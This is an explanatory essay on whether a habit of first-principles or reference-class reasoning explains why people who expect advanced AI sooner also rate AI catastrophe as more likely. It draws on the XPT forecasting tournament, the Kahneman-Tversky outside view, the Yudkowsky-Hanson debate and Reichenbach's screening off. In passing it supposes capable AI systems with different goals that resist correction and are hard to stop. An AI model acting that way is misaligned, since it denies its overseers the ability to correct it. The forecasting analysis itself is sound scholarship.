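# First-principles and reference-class reasoning as a common cause of AI timeline and AI risk estimates

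## Who gives early dates and high risks, and the proposed explanation

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the year when a machine can first pass for a human in a long written conversation. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, or the extinction of humanity, by a stated date. The two are separate questions, since someone could expect very capable machines within ten years and think them harmless. In practice, people who expect very capable AI sooner also tend to think disaster more likely. One explanation is that both estimates depend on how a person reasons about the future in general, with some people trusting arguments built up from how a thing works and others trusting the record of similar cases.

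Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were domain experts. Superforecasters are people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, where the questions were mostly geopolitical, such as who would win a foreign election, and resolved within about two years. FRI chose the domain experts for their knowledge of AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and didn't require a forecasting record. By the end of the tournament, the AI experts expected advanced AI fourteen years sooner than the superforecasters did, and their estimate of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was about eight times as high.

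### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first wrote down their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each participant also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments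 and explanations had helped most, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

Paying people for accuracy is harder when the answer is decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". FRI promised bonuses for accurate answers to questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. The idea is that if the target group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer carefully. The method fails if the target group is badly chosen. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random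 New Yorker's answer to a hard question may do best to say 50%.

Karger and his collaborators had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third simply gave their opinions, a third were rewarded for accuracy, and a third had to predict what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. This is decent support for the method over short horizons, but not over eighty years. In any case, the XPT's headline figures are mainly the participants' own probabilities, which carried no reward.

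### The dates and the risks

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the dates, and Karger went through the risk figures in his interview. These were the medians when the tournament closed in October 2022:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

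Extinction here includes any fall in the world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. "Advanced AI" means a single, publicly known system that can answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine.

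The AI experts' date comes from only nine people, compared with 32 to 34 superforecasters. Adding the experts on other risks brings the number to about two dozen and leaves the median at 2046, which somewhat eases the concern about the small sample. Both groups were also very unsure. The 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for AI experts, so each group's central date falls well inside the other's range.

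Forecasts for other milestones were very different. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour or would bring about an equally deep transformation. AI experts gave 20%. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and AI experts gave 15%. Hadshar notes that some of these answers are inconsistent. In the same survey, the AI experts gave only a 5% chance of such growth by 2100, which should be at least as high as their figure for 2070. No single date from the XPT therefore deserves much weight, but the AI experts gave the earlier date or the higher probability on every one of these milestones.

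Experts and superforecasters differed much less on dates than on risk. Karger stressed that both groups expected AI to advance quickly. Asked when an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers, the experts answered 2038 and the superforecasters 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts on short-run questions hardly differed. So the link between early dates and high risks in the XPT appears in forecasts about events decades away, but barely in forecasts about the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

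The figures are from 2022, and the timeline gap looks different in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expects AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

### How far to trust the comparison

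Some of the difference between the groups may come from who signed up. About 500 people applied, research assistants judged which of them were experts, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. (A reader quoted these figures from the tournament's report beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).) Experts recruited elsewhere might well have been less worried. Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

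Estimates of small probabilities can also change greatly with how the question is asked. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. It then showed the same people the known odds of eight or ten rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. FRI found in a follow-up that some of them had just picked the lowest number on offer. Superforecasters use probabilities all the time and most of the experts had thought about the question before, so their estimates would presumably change less, but FRI had not yet tried this on either group when Karger gave the interview. It is therefore safer to rely on which of the two groups gave the higher estimate than on the size of either group's estimate.

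### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that debate would bring the groups together, but it mostly did not. The superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2100 went from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but as a ratio it only fell from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger put little weight on even this change. It was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and the participants had spent months arguing in teams. Dropout is another difficulty, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much either.

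During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' answers rose by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one or two of them changing their minds could account for the increase.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's main report, described "minimal convergence of beliefs". A later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), proposed a reason. If participants had weighed the evidence methodically, they should have changed one another's minds. Their failure to do so is less surprising if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions that would not be resolved in time to prove them wrong. In support, the article notes that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme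 long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may well explain why participants kept their views, but it doesn't explain why the two groups started so far apart.

### A common cause

Karger, who read the debates as they happened, recalled one kind of exchange that made no progress. An expert would say he had taken his forecast from *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. They disagreed about what counts as a reason for a forecast as well as about AI.

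Estimates of the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, also fit with this. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer, about 0.004% by 2100. Karger observed that this is perhaps the easiest risk to find a base rate for, meaning the frequency of an outcome among past cases of the same kind. AI has no such record, and the two groups were further apart on it, in percentage points, than on any other risk.

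The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that the disagreement does not come entirely from beliefs specific to AI. The evidence is not decisive, because Karger offered other explanations. These participants may think the world is fragile in general, or they may expect AI to make nuclear and biological dangers worse.

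One reader of FRI's announcement wrote that the disagreement over AI risk centred on "whether to take the inside or outside view on AI". The inside view, or first-principles reasoning, means forecasting from a model of how something works, often through several steps of inference. The outside view, or reference-class reasoning, means forecasting from how often similar things have happened. A person's reasoning style is a stable tendency to favour one over the other.

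Reasoning style could push both estimates at once. A first-principles reasoner may argue that AI has improved as computing power has grown, that computing power is still growing, and that machines will therefore match people before long. She may also argue that a system more capable than its makers, with slightly different goals, would be very hard to stop. A reference-class reasoner may point out that people have wrongly announced human-level AI before, and that no new technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years. He ends up with a late date and a low risk after thinking little about how AI works. XPT participants used both sorts of argument about dates. Hadshar reports that their grounds for shorter timelines included the continuation of "scaling laws", the regularities by which AI models improve with size and computing power, and that their grounds for longer timelines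 included the poor record of past predictions about AI.

On this account, reasoning style is a common cause of AI timeline and risk estimates. It influences both, so they are correlated even though neither causes the other. The explanation depends on four premises.

1. The two camps reason differently. People who are worried about AI rely on first-principles reasoning more than sceptics do, and this is a settled habit.
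2. Reasoning style moves timelines. The same person, with the same knowledge of AI, would give a different date if she reasoned in the other way.
3. Reasoning style moves risk estimates, again with knowledge of AI held constant.
4. Reasoning style accounts for the link between early dates and high risks better than object-level beliefs do. An object-level belief is a belief about AI itself, such as how likely it is to acquire dangerous goals, as opposed to a belief about how to forecast.

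Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. The camps might differ in reasoning style without that difference affecting their estimates. Or style might affect the timeline estimates but not the risk estimates, in which case it could not explain why early dates and high risks go together.

The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because there is a simpler explanation. According to Karger's summary for Rodriguez and Harris, the debates were full of object-level beliefs. The worried participants expected faster progress, had more doubts about whether anyone could align AI systems with human values, and thought people would keep using the systems as they grew more powerful. The less worried expected progress to slow, were more hopeful about alignment, and trusted regulation or collective action to keep risky systems out of use. Anyone who holds the worried participants'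 beliefs will give an early date and a high risk, however they formed those beliefs.

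## What separates first-principles from reference-class reasoning

Testing the common-cause explanation requires a way to tell the two styles apart. Psychologists first drew the distinction for ordinary projects, such as writing a textbook or putting up a building, where it is fairly easy to apply. It is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about which past events resemble AI, or whether any do.

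### Planning and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. A publisher estimating the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about how well novels usually sell.

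Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely on the details of the case at hand, even when those details are scanty and unreliable, and neglect how similar cases turned out. They used this to explain the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Someone planning a building works through the stages and sees no particular reason for delay, because a strike, a late delivery and a month of terrible weather are each unlikely. But if there are ten such possible delays, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%. People seldom allow for this, and the safety margins they add are usually too small. Kahneman and Tversky called this way of planning the internal approach. They recommended the external approach, which is to ask how long such projects usually take, without trying to imagine what might go wrong.

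They did not want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case. In their procedure, the forecaster finds the average outcome in a reference class, makes her own estimate from the details, judges how well estimates of that sort predict outcomes, and then moves hers towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes, which is 1 if the estimates predict outcomes perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. In the paper's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. With an r of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Nor can anyone calculate r for estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

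*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the two approaches the inside view and the outside view, and illustrates them with a committee on which Kahneman had served. In 1976 the committee was designing a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member who knew most about curriculum design how other teams had fared from a similar point. The man said that about 40% had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought their own team was slightly below average. The committee dropped the subject, carried on with its plan, and finished about eight years later.

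Kahneman agreed that one committee proves little. He called the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" when he retold the story in McKinsey Quarterly. He based his argument on the general point that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Planners have since turned this into a formal method for large projects, called reference class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended in 2005 that planners use it alongside their traditional methods.

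Kahneman and Tversky recognised that the external approach doesn't suit essentially unique problems, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. With little or no relevant record to consult, an expert would have to rely on singular information alone. People have disputed for more than twenty years whether predicting the arrival of human-level AI is also a problem of this kind.

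### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that nobody could take an outside view of when AI would arrive, because nothing in the past was similar enough. He said the curriculum forecast had worked because its reference class was obvious, whereas people who have to construct a class after they start thinking about a question tend to choose one that gives the answer they want. Hanson had suggested using all events that someone had predicted while calling them unprecedented. Yudkowsky asked why he had not chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought that first-principles reasoning could not supply the date either, and that anyone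 who put a number on it was bound to fail.

Hanson's reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important problems as unique even when they have information about similar cases. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He compared this with simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

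Five years later Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, named the problem "reference class tennis". He set out three classes that people might use to forecast the effects of self-improving AI:

| Who chose it | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger called taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing will happen, since such beliefs have always been wrong |
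| Hanson | Past jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry | The whole economy will grow far faster |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the beginning of human design | Forecasts based on the past will prove far too cautious |

Hanson extrapolated from past growth rates. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years, that of farmers doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these rates, he expected the economy to double every one to two weeks in the next phase of growth. Hanson reasoned from a reference class and predicted faster growth than almost anyone who argues from first principles, contrary to the common-cause explanation's claim that reference-class reasoners expect little to change.

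Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works in some settings, such as predicting when students will finish their essays. Japanese students who expected to finish ten days before the deadline actually finished one day before it, and said they had usually done so in the past. A student's past essays resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other, so there is little to argue about. The invention of farming, the origin of life and failed prophecies don't resemble one another or AI that closely.

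In a comment on the essay, Hanson objected that he had never offered one projection as the end of the argument. He regarded inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. An outside view uses categories close to the surface that many people have found useful, while an inside view uses concepts about inner workings and longer chains of inference. He worried about how well anyone had tested concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) reports that Hanson thought it far too easy to invent new theories about distant matters, and wanted people to show first that a theory worked on familiar ones. For a truly new situation, Yudkowsky recommended reasoning about causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

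### Wider meanings

By 2021, people in the AI debate were using the terms much more broadly. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed what he had heard people call an outside view in hundreds of conversations. The list included extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group such as surveyed experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, which he called the anti-weirdness heuristic. His list for "inside view" included detailed causal models, expertise in a subject, deference to a few trusted individuals, and intuitions from imagining the future in detail. Both lists included a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system and when someone will be able to afford that much.

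Kokotajlo complained that the other methods were benefiting from the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who calls something unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset of similar cases, or may just find the idea strange. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and recommended dropping both terms. He had compiled the lists from memory, so the fraction is only an impression. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a term. Another reader still found the distinction useful, because the methods on the outside list use patterns while those on the inside list use mechanisms.

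That is a reasonable defence of using the terms in conversation, but it doesn't help much with sorting people into camps. One sceptic may have counted how often past technologies caused disasters, another may have read a survey of experts, and a third may find the subject too strange to take seriously. All three could say they were taking the outside view. If they gave similar risk estimates, it would be hard to say what caused the similarity.

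Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, draws a related distinction. A sequence thinker breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that seem unreliable, however dramatic their conclusions. Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. The sequence thinker multiplies a small probability by an enormous benefit, reduces the result because experts are doubtful and such charities have a worse record, and still favours space research. The cluster thinker makes the same calculation but treats it as one very uncertain consideration among several, and chooses the vaccines.

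Karnofsky thought that long chains of reasoning are fragile. He cited Hanson's ten-step argument for having one's body frozen after death, in which each step has a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying ten such numbers gives between 0.1% and 11%. If one step should have had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a step that unlikely, the answer would be thousands of times too high. Yet Karnofsky also thought that sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and for making predictions in radically unfamiliar conditions, and that the world had too little of it.

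Karnofsky's distinction overlaps with the one between first-principles and reference-class reasoning, but it is not the same. Both of his imaginary donors considered the charities' track records, but they combined that evidence with the rest in different ways. His essay is also about making good decisions, and he says that cluster thinking does not automatically turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. A cluster thinker might give the argument for AI catastrophe little weight in her decisions without thinking catastrophe improbable, so cluster thinking alone cannot explain why someone's risk estimate is low.

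### The reference class problem

The difficulty Yudkowsky raised about AI is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of 60 will live to 80. He smokes, he runs marathons, and both his parents lived past 90. The insurer's figures for smokers, runners and people with long-lived parents all differ. It could look for people who share all these characteristics, but the more characteristics it adds, the fewer people it will find, until only the man himself is left. Kahneman and Tversky had met the same difficulty with books. A publisher can compare a new book with others by its author, others on its topic, or hardback novels in general. A broad class gives better statistics, but its books have less in common with the new one.

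Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separated a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which number is the man's real probability of reaching 80, when each class gives a different one. Hájek's solution is that probabilities are always relative to some condition. The man has one probability given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and these no more conflict than his distances from Paris and from Rome. Hájek conceded that this leaves the epistemological problem of which number the insurer should use to set a price.

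Treating probabilities as degrees of belief, as forecasters usually do, doesn't remove the difficulty. Devanesan (2023) argues in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a person must still work out which objective considerations ought to constrain her beliefs. An insurer with thousands of customers can check which classes have predicted deaths best, but nobody can do that for the first arrival of human-level AI. The forecaster has to judge which resemblances matter, and for that she needs some idea of what causes the outcome. If she classes AI with electricity and aircraft, she assumes that whatever kept those under human control will also work for AI, whereas classing it with new intelligent species means assuming that what matters is how well a thing can pursue its own goals.

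First-principles reasoning depends on past cases too. The argument that more computing power will produce more capable machines would be unsupported without a record of what earlier increases achieved. So neither style exists in a pure form, at least for AI.

Muehlhauser gives the best reply to this. He agrees that an outside view works best when the cases in the class have a similar causal structure to the one in question. He advises using many reference classes, weighting each by relevance, combining the results, and then adjusting if there is good inside information. A visitor choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own past enjoyment of the cuisine. If she had just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet, she would adjust the result because she knows how the fruit works. She needs some sense of which evidence is relevant,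 but not a theory of why people enjoy restaurants. Misjudging any one source would also have a limited effect on the result.

Yudkowsky's objection still partly holds, because a person could choose ten reference classes that all give the answer she wants. But the reply does show that people can depend on causal theories to very different degrees, which is all the common-cause explanation requires. One way to tell which kind of reasoning someone relies on is to ask what would change her forecast. Someone relying on base rates would lower her risk estimate if several more technologies turned out harmless, while someone relying on first principles would lower it only if a mistake were found in the argument that capable systems will resist correction.

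### Four tendencies inside "reasoning style"

The phrase "reasoning style" covers at least four tendencies, which could affect AI forecasts in different ways.

1. Trust in multi-step arguments. A person with this tendency accepts a surprising conclusion if each step looks sound to her. This could make her date earlier or later. She might conclude that growing computing power will soon produce human-level machines, or that present methods lack something essential.
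2. Trust in base rates. She relies on them even when she cannot explain them. The result depends on the class, as taw and Hanson demonstrated.
3. Trust in trend extrapolation. She expects a measured series to continue at its past rate. Extending the growth of computing power tends to give an early date, and extending the much slower growth of the world economy tends to give a late one. Neither says much about catastrophe, since there is no series of AI catastrophes to extend.
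4. A default expectation that the world changes slowly. She assumes that the coming decades will look much like the last few, and wants strong evidence before she gives this up. It makes her date later and her risk estimate lower.

People in the AI debate combine these in different ways. Hanson and taw both relied on past cases, but only taw expected the world to carry on as before. Yudkowsky relied on causal arguments and in 2005 refused to give a date. Karnofsky thought "regression to normality" (demanding stronger support for stranger conclusions) was only loosely related to cluster thinking.

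A forecaster may trust both arguments and base rates and become more confident when the two agree, or distrust both and give a very wide range of dates. Trusting one more means trusting the other less only within a single forecast, as in Kahneman and Tversky's formula, where the forecaster's own estimate has a weight of r and the class average a weight of 1 − r. A questionnaire that asked people only which of the two they preferred would not identify those who trust both or neither.

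The expectation of slow change is the only one of the four that pushes both estimates in a fixed direction. This makes it the most promising candidate for a common cause, but it is also the least like a forecasting method. "The world changes slowly" is a claim about the world, which someone may believe because of past cases, an argument about how economies adjust, or temperament. Even if this expectation explained why early timelines and high risk estimates go together, that would not show that the two camps disagree because some people trust arguments and others trust the record.

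### Trends, analogies and deference

Trend extrapolation is the most important case to classify because so many short AI timelines depend on it. The common-cause explanation groups it with abstract argument, although extending a trend relies on past data and very little theory. Kokotajlo had heard people call it an outside view, but call it an inside view when it came with an argument for choosing that particular trend.

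Muehlhauser gives an example in which the outside view predicted faster progress than the inside view, reversing the usual pairing. The speed of individual computer processors had grown steadily for decades, through several changes of technology, so an outside view suggested that it would keep growing. An inside view, based on the physics of heat and energy use, suggested that growth would stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. This is a less clear success for the inside view than it seems, because a researcher who investigated the episode for Muehlhauser reported in the comments finding timely warnings about the physical limits in the industry's technical roadmaps, but nobody who predicted that those limits would actually end the trend.

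Extrapolation can also be a conservative habit. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a review of failed forecasts by the European Union's security research institute, treats extending present trends as a typical mistake of people who expect the future to resemble the present. Even Kahneman and Tversky suggested using a trend to forecast England's share of the world market for urban transport systems in 2000. Their starting point was England's current share in various technologies, which they proposed adjusting for the long-term trend in its trade.

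People who forecast AI from a trend in computing power claim that computing power will keep growing at its past rate and that a certain amount of it will produce a certain capability. The claim about growth is close to reference-class reasoning, since anyone can check it against how long similar trends have lasted. The claim about capability needs a theory of how computing power turns into ability, and the theory can greatly affect the forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved its forecasters' median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. These improvements changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI had.

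Extending a measured series is therefore best treated as a separate tendency, closer to reference-class than to first-principles reasoning, while inferring a capability from the series belongs to a multi-step argument. How researchers classify people affects any test of the explanation. If they count everyone who extrapolates from computing power as a first-principles reasoner, they will find that first-principles reasoners give early dates, partly because of that classification. If they count the same people as reference-class reasoners, they will find evidence against the explanation.

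An analogy with a single case seems to depend mainly on first-principles reasoning, although it resembles reference-class reasoning with a class of one. Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, while Yudkowsky denied that analogies were outside views at all, and Yudkowsky seems right on this point. The frequency of an outcome in one case can only be 0% or 100%, so nearly everything depends on the claimed resemblance. Someone who says that AI will displace people as people displaced other species has to explain why the same causes would operate, and that explanation is a short first-principles argument. She would be using a base rate if she collected other cases of new species arriving, including those in which nothing was displaced, and based her estimate on how often displacement occurred.

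Deference to experts is harder to classify. Karnofsky counted expert opinion as an outside view, and Kokotajlo had heard people use "outside view" for deference to a crowd but "inside view" for deference to a trusted few. An XPT expert took his forecast from *The Precipice*, so it reflects Toby Ord's reasoning more than the expert's own.

Whom a person trusts may be more revealing. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives two reasons for taking Yudkowsky's views seriously: he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. It weighs these against his history of dramatic predictions that seem to have been overconfident. Someone who values sustained argument may defer to him anyway, while someone who goes by track records probably won't. Researchers could also ask people for what Kokotajlo calls an independent impression,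 which is what they would think if they deferred to nobody. Comparing it with their final estimates would show how much of each forecast came from other people.

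## What a common cause would have to show in the data

If researchers could measure reasoning style well enough to compare people, the common-cause explanation would predict that, among people who reason in the same way, those with early AI timelines are no more worried about AI risk than those with late ones. This prediction follows from a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time* (1956).

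### Screening off

Reichenbach held that when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier factor causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady are each ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. This is because they eat together, and the restaurant serves tainted food one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of illness on those nights and a 10% chance on the others.

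On the nights with tainted food, both actors are ill 64% of the time, which is exactly 80% of 80%. So anyone who knows that the food was bad learns nothing more about the leading lady by hearing that the leading man is ill. Reichenbach's term for this is that the tainted food screens off one illness from the other. For two events A and B with a common cause C, the condition is:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

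Here P(A | C) is the probability of A given that C occurs. The same equation must hold when C doesn't occur, and C must make both A and B more likely.

If a first-principles style is the common cause of early AI dates and high risk estimates, the two should be correlated across the whole population, but not within the group of first-principles reasoners or within the group of reference-class reasoners.

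A common cause can explain a correlation across a population without explaining every case. When both actors are ill, there is an 88% chance that they ate tainted food, so about one time in eight they fell ill for other reasons. Similarly, reasoning style could explain the link between early timelines and high risk estimates across thousands of people, even though some of them reached both estimates another way.

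Screening off would not prove that reasoning style is a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a factor can meet Reichenbach's conditions without causing either event. The same pattern appears when the causes form a chain. A person might become convinced by trends in computing power that human-level AI is near, lose faith in historical comparisons as a result, and only then accept the arguments for catastrophe. Her reasoning style would screen off her timeline estimate from her risk estimate, even though the timeline estimate came first. Researchers can't distinguish this chain from a common cause by surveying people only once.

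### Other ways to produce the link

Early dates might raise risk estimates directly. If human-level AI arrives in five years, people have less time to work out how to control it than if it arrives in fifty. Early dates also raise risk estimates arithmetically, because most risk questions have a deadline. Two people might agree that human-level AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction. If one thinks there is a 90% chance that it arrives in time to cause extinction by 2100, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance, their risk estimates will be 9% and 5%. XPT superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070.

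Researchers could test whether timelines directly affect risk estimates by changing people's predicted dates for AI and seeing whether their risk estimates change too. If reasoning style were the only cause of the link, persuading someone to give an earlier date without altering how she reasons would leave her risk estimate unchanged. Researchers could also remove the arithmetical effect by asking everyone to estimate the risk assuming AI arrives in a particular year.

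Both estimates might instead depend on a belief about AI itself, such as the belief that larger versions of present systems will soon pursue goals of their own. The correlation between the estimates would then remain among people with the same reasoning style, but disappear among people who share the belief. Its disappearance alone would not refute the common-cause explanation, because their reasoning style may have led them to the belief. For example, someone who trusts multi-step arguments may be more easily persuaded that AI systems will resist correction. Researchers would need to check whether reasoning style predicts the beliefs that account for the correlation.

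People may also choose a way of reasoning because it supports what they already think. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so people who fear one have to argue from mechanisms, while sceptics can easily cite failed predictions. A questionnaire about how people reason on AI would then partly measure their opinions of AI. Controlling for reasoning style could make the correlation between the two estimates disappear even if style caused neither. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure style on unrelated subjects, preferably before people have formed a view about AI.

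Finally, the link might come from who ends up in the sample, since the audience at a public event can give very different estimates from AI researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member surveyed before an event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 40% to 60%. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023, the median answer was 5% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

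The way a sample is selected can weaken a link between timelines and risk estimates as well as create one. In a hypothetical population of 400 people, dates and risk estimates are unrelated, with 100 people in each combination of early or late and worried or calm. If an event attracts everyone who expects AI soon or fears it, only the 100 people with late dates and no worries stay at home. Half of the attendees with early dates are worried, compared with all of those with late dates, so a survey of the audience would find that late dates go with high risk estimates, the reverse of the usual pattern. Combining people from a community where early dates and worry are both common with people from one where both are rare would produce the usual pattern. The XPT, which recruited experts and superforecasters separately, is open to that objection.

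### Partial correlation and measurement error

Style, dates and risk estimates all come in degrees, so researchers would usually test for screening off with a partial correlation. This is the correlation that remains between two quantities after allowing for a third. Let T be how early a person's date is, R her risk estimate, and S her score for first-principles reasoning. The formula is:

r(TR, allowing for S) = (r(TR) − r(TS) × r(RS)) / √((1 − r(TS)²) × (1 − r(RS)²))

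The top line subtracts the correlation that style would produce by itself, and the bottom line rescales the remainder.

Suppose that reasoning style is the only reason the two estimates correlate, and that it correlates 0.7 with each. The estimates then correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. The numerator of the formula is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero, as Reichenbach's principle requires.

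No questionnaire measures reasoning style perfectly, however. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest comes from sources such as ambiguous wording or careless answers. If the reliability is 0.6, the correlation between measured style and each estimate is 0.7 times the square root of 0.6, or about 0.54. The partial correlation between the two estimates, controlling for measured style, is then (0.49 − 0.294) / (1 − 0.294), or about 0.28. A researcher who saw the correlation fall only from 0.49 to 0.28 might conclude that something besides style also links the estimates, although in this example style is the entire cause.

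The same calculation for other reliabilities gives these results:

| Reliability of the style measure | Correlation of style with each estimate | Partial correlation left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Sorting people into two camps causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Reichenbach's principle points out that a coarse version of a common cause generally fails to screen off its effects. If style followed a bell curve and a researcher measured it perfectly but then split people at the median, a partial correlation of about 0.26 would remain. People within each half would still differ in style, and those differences would still affect both estimates.

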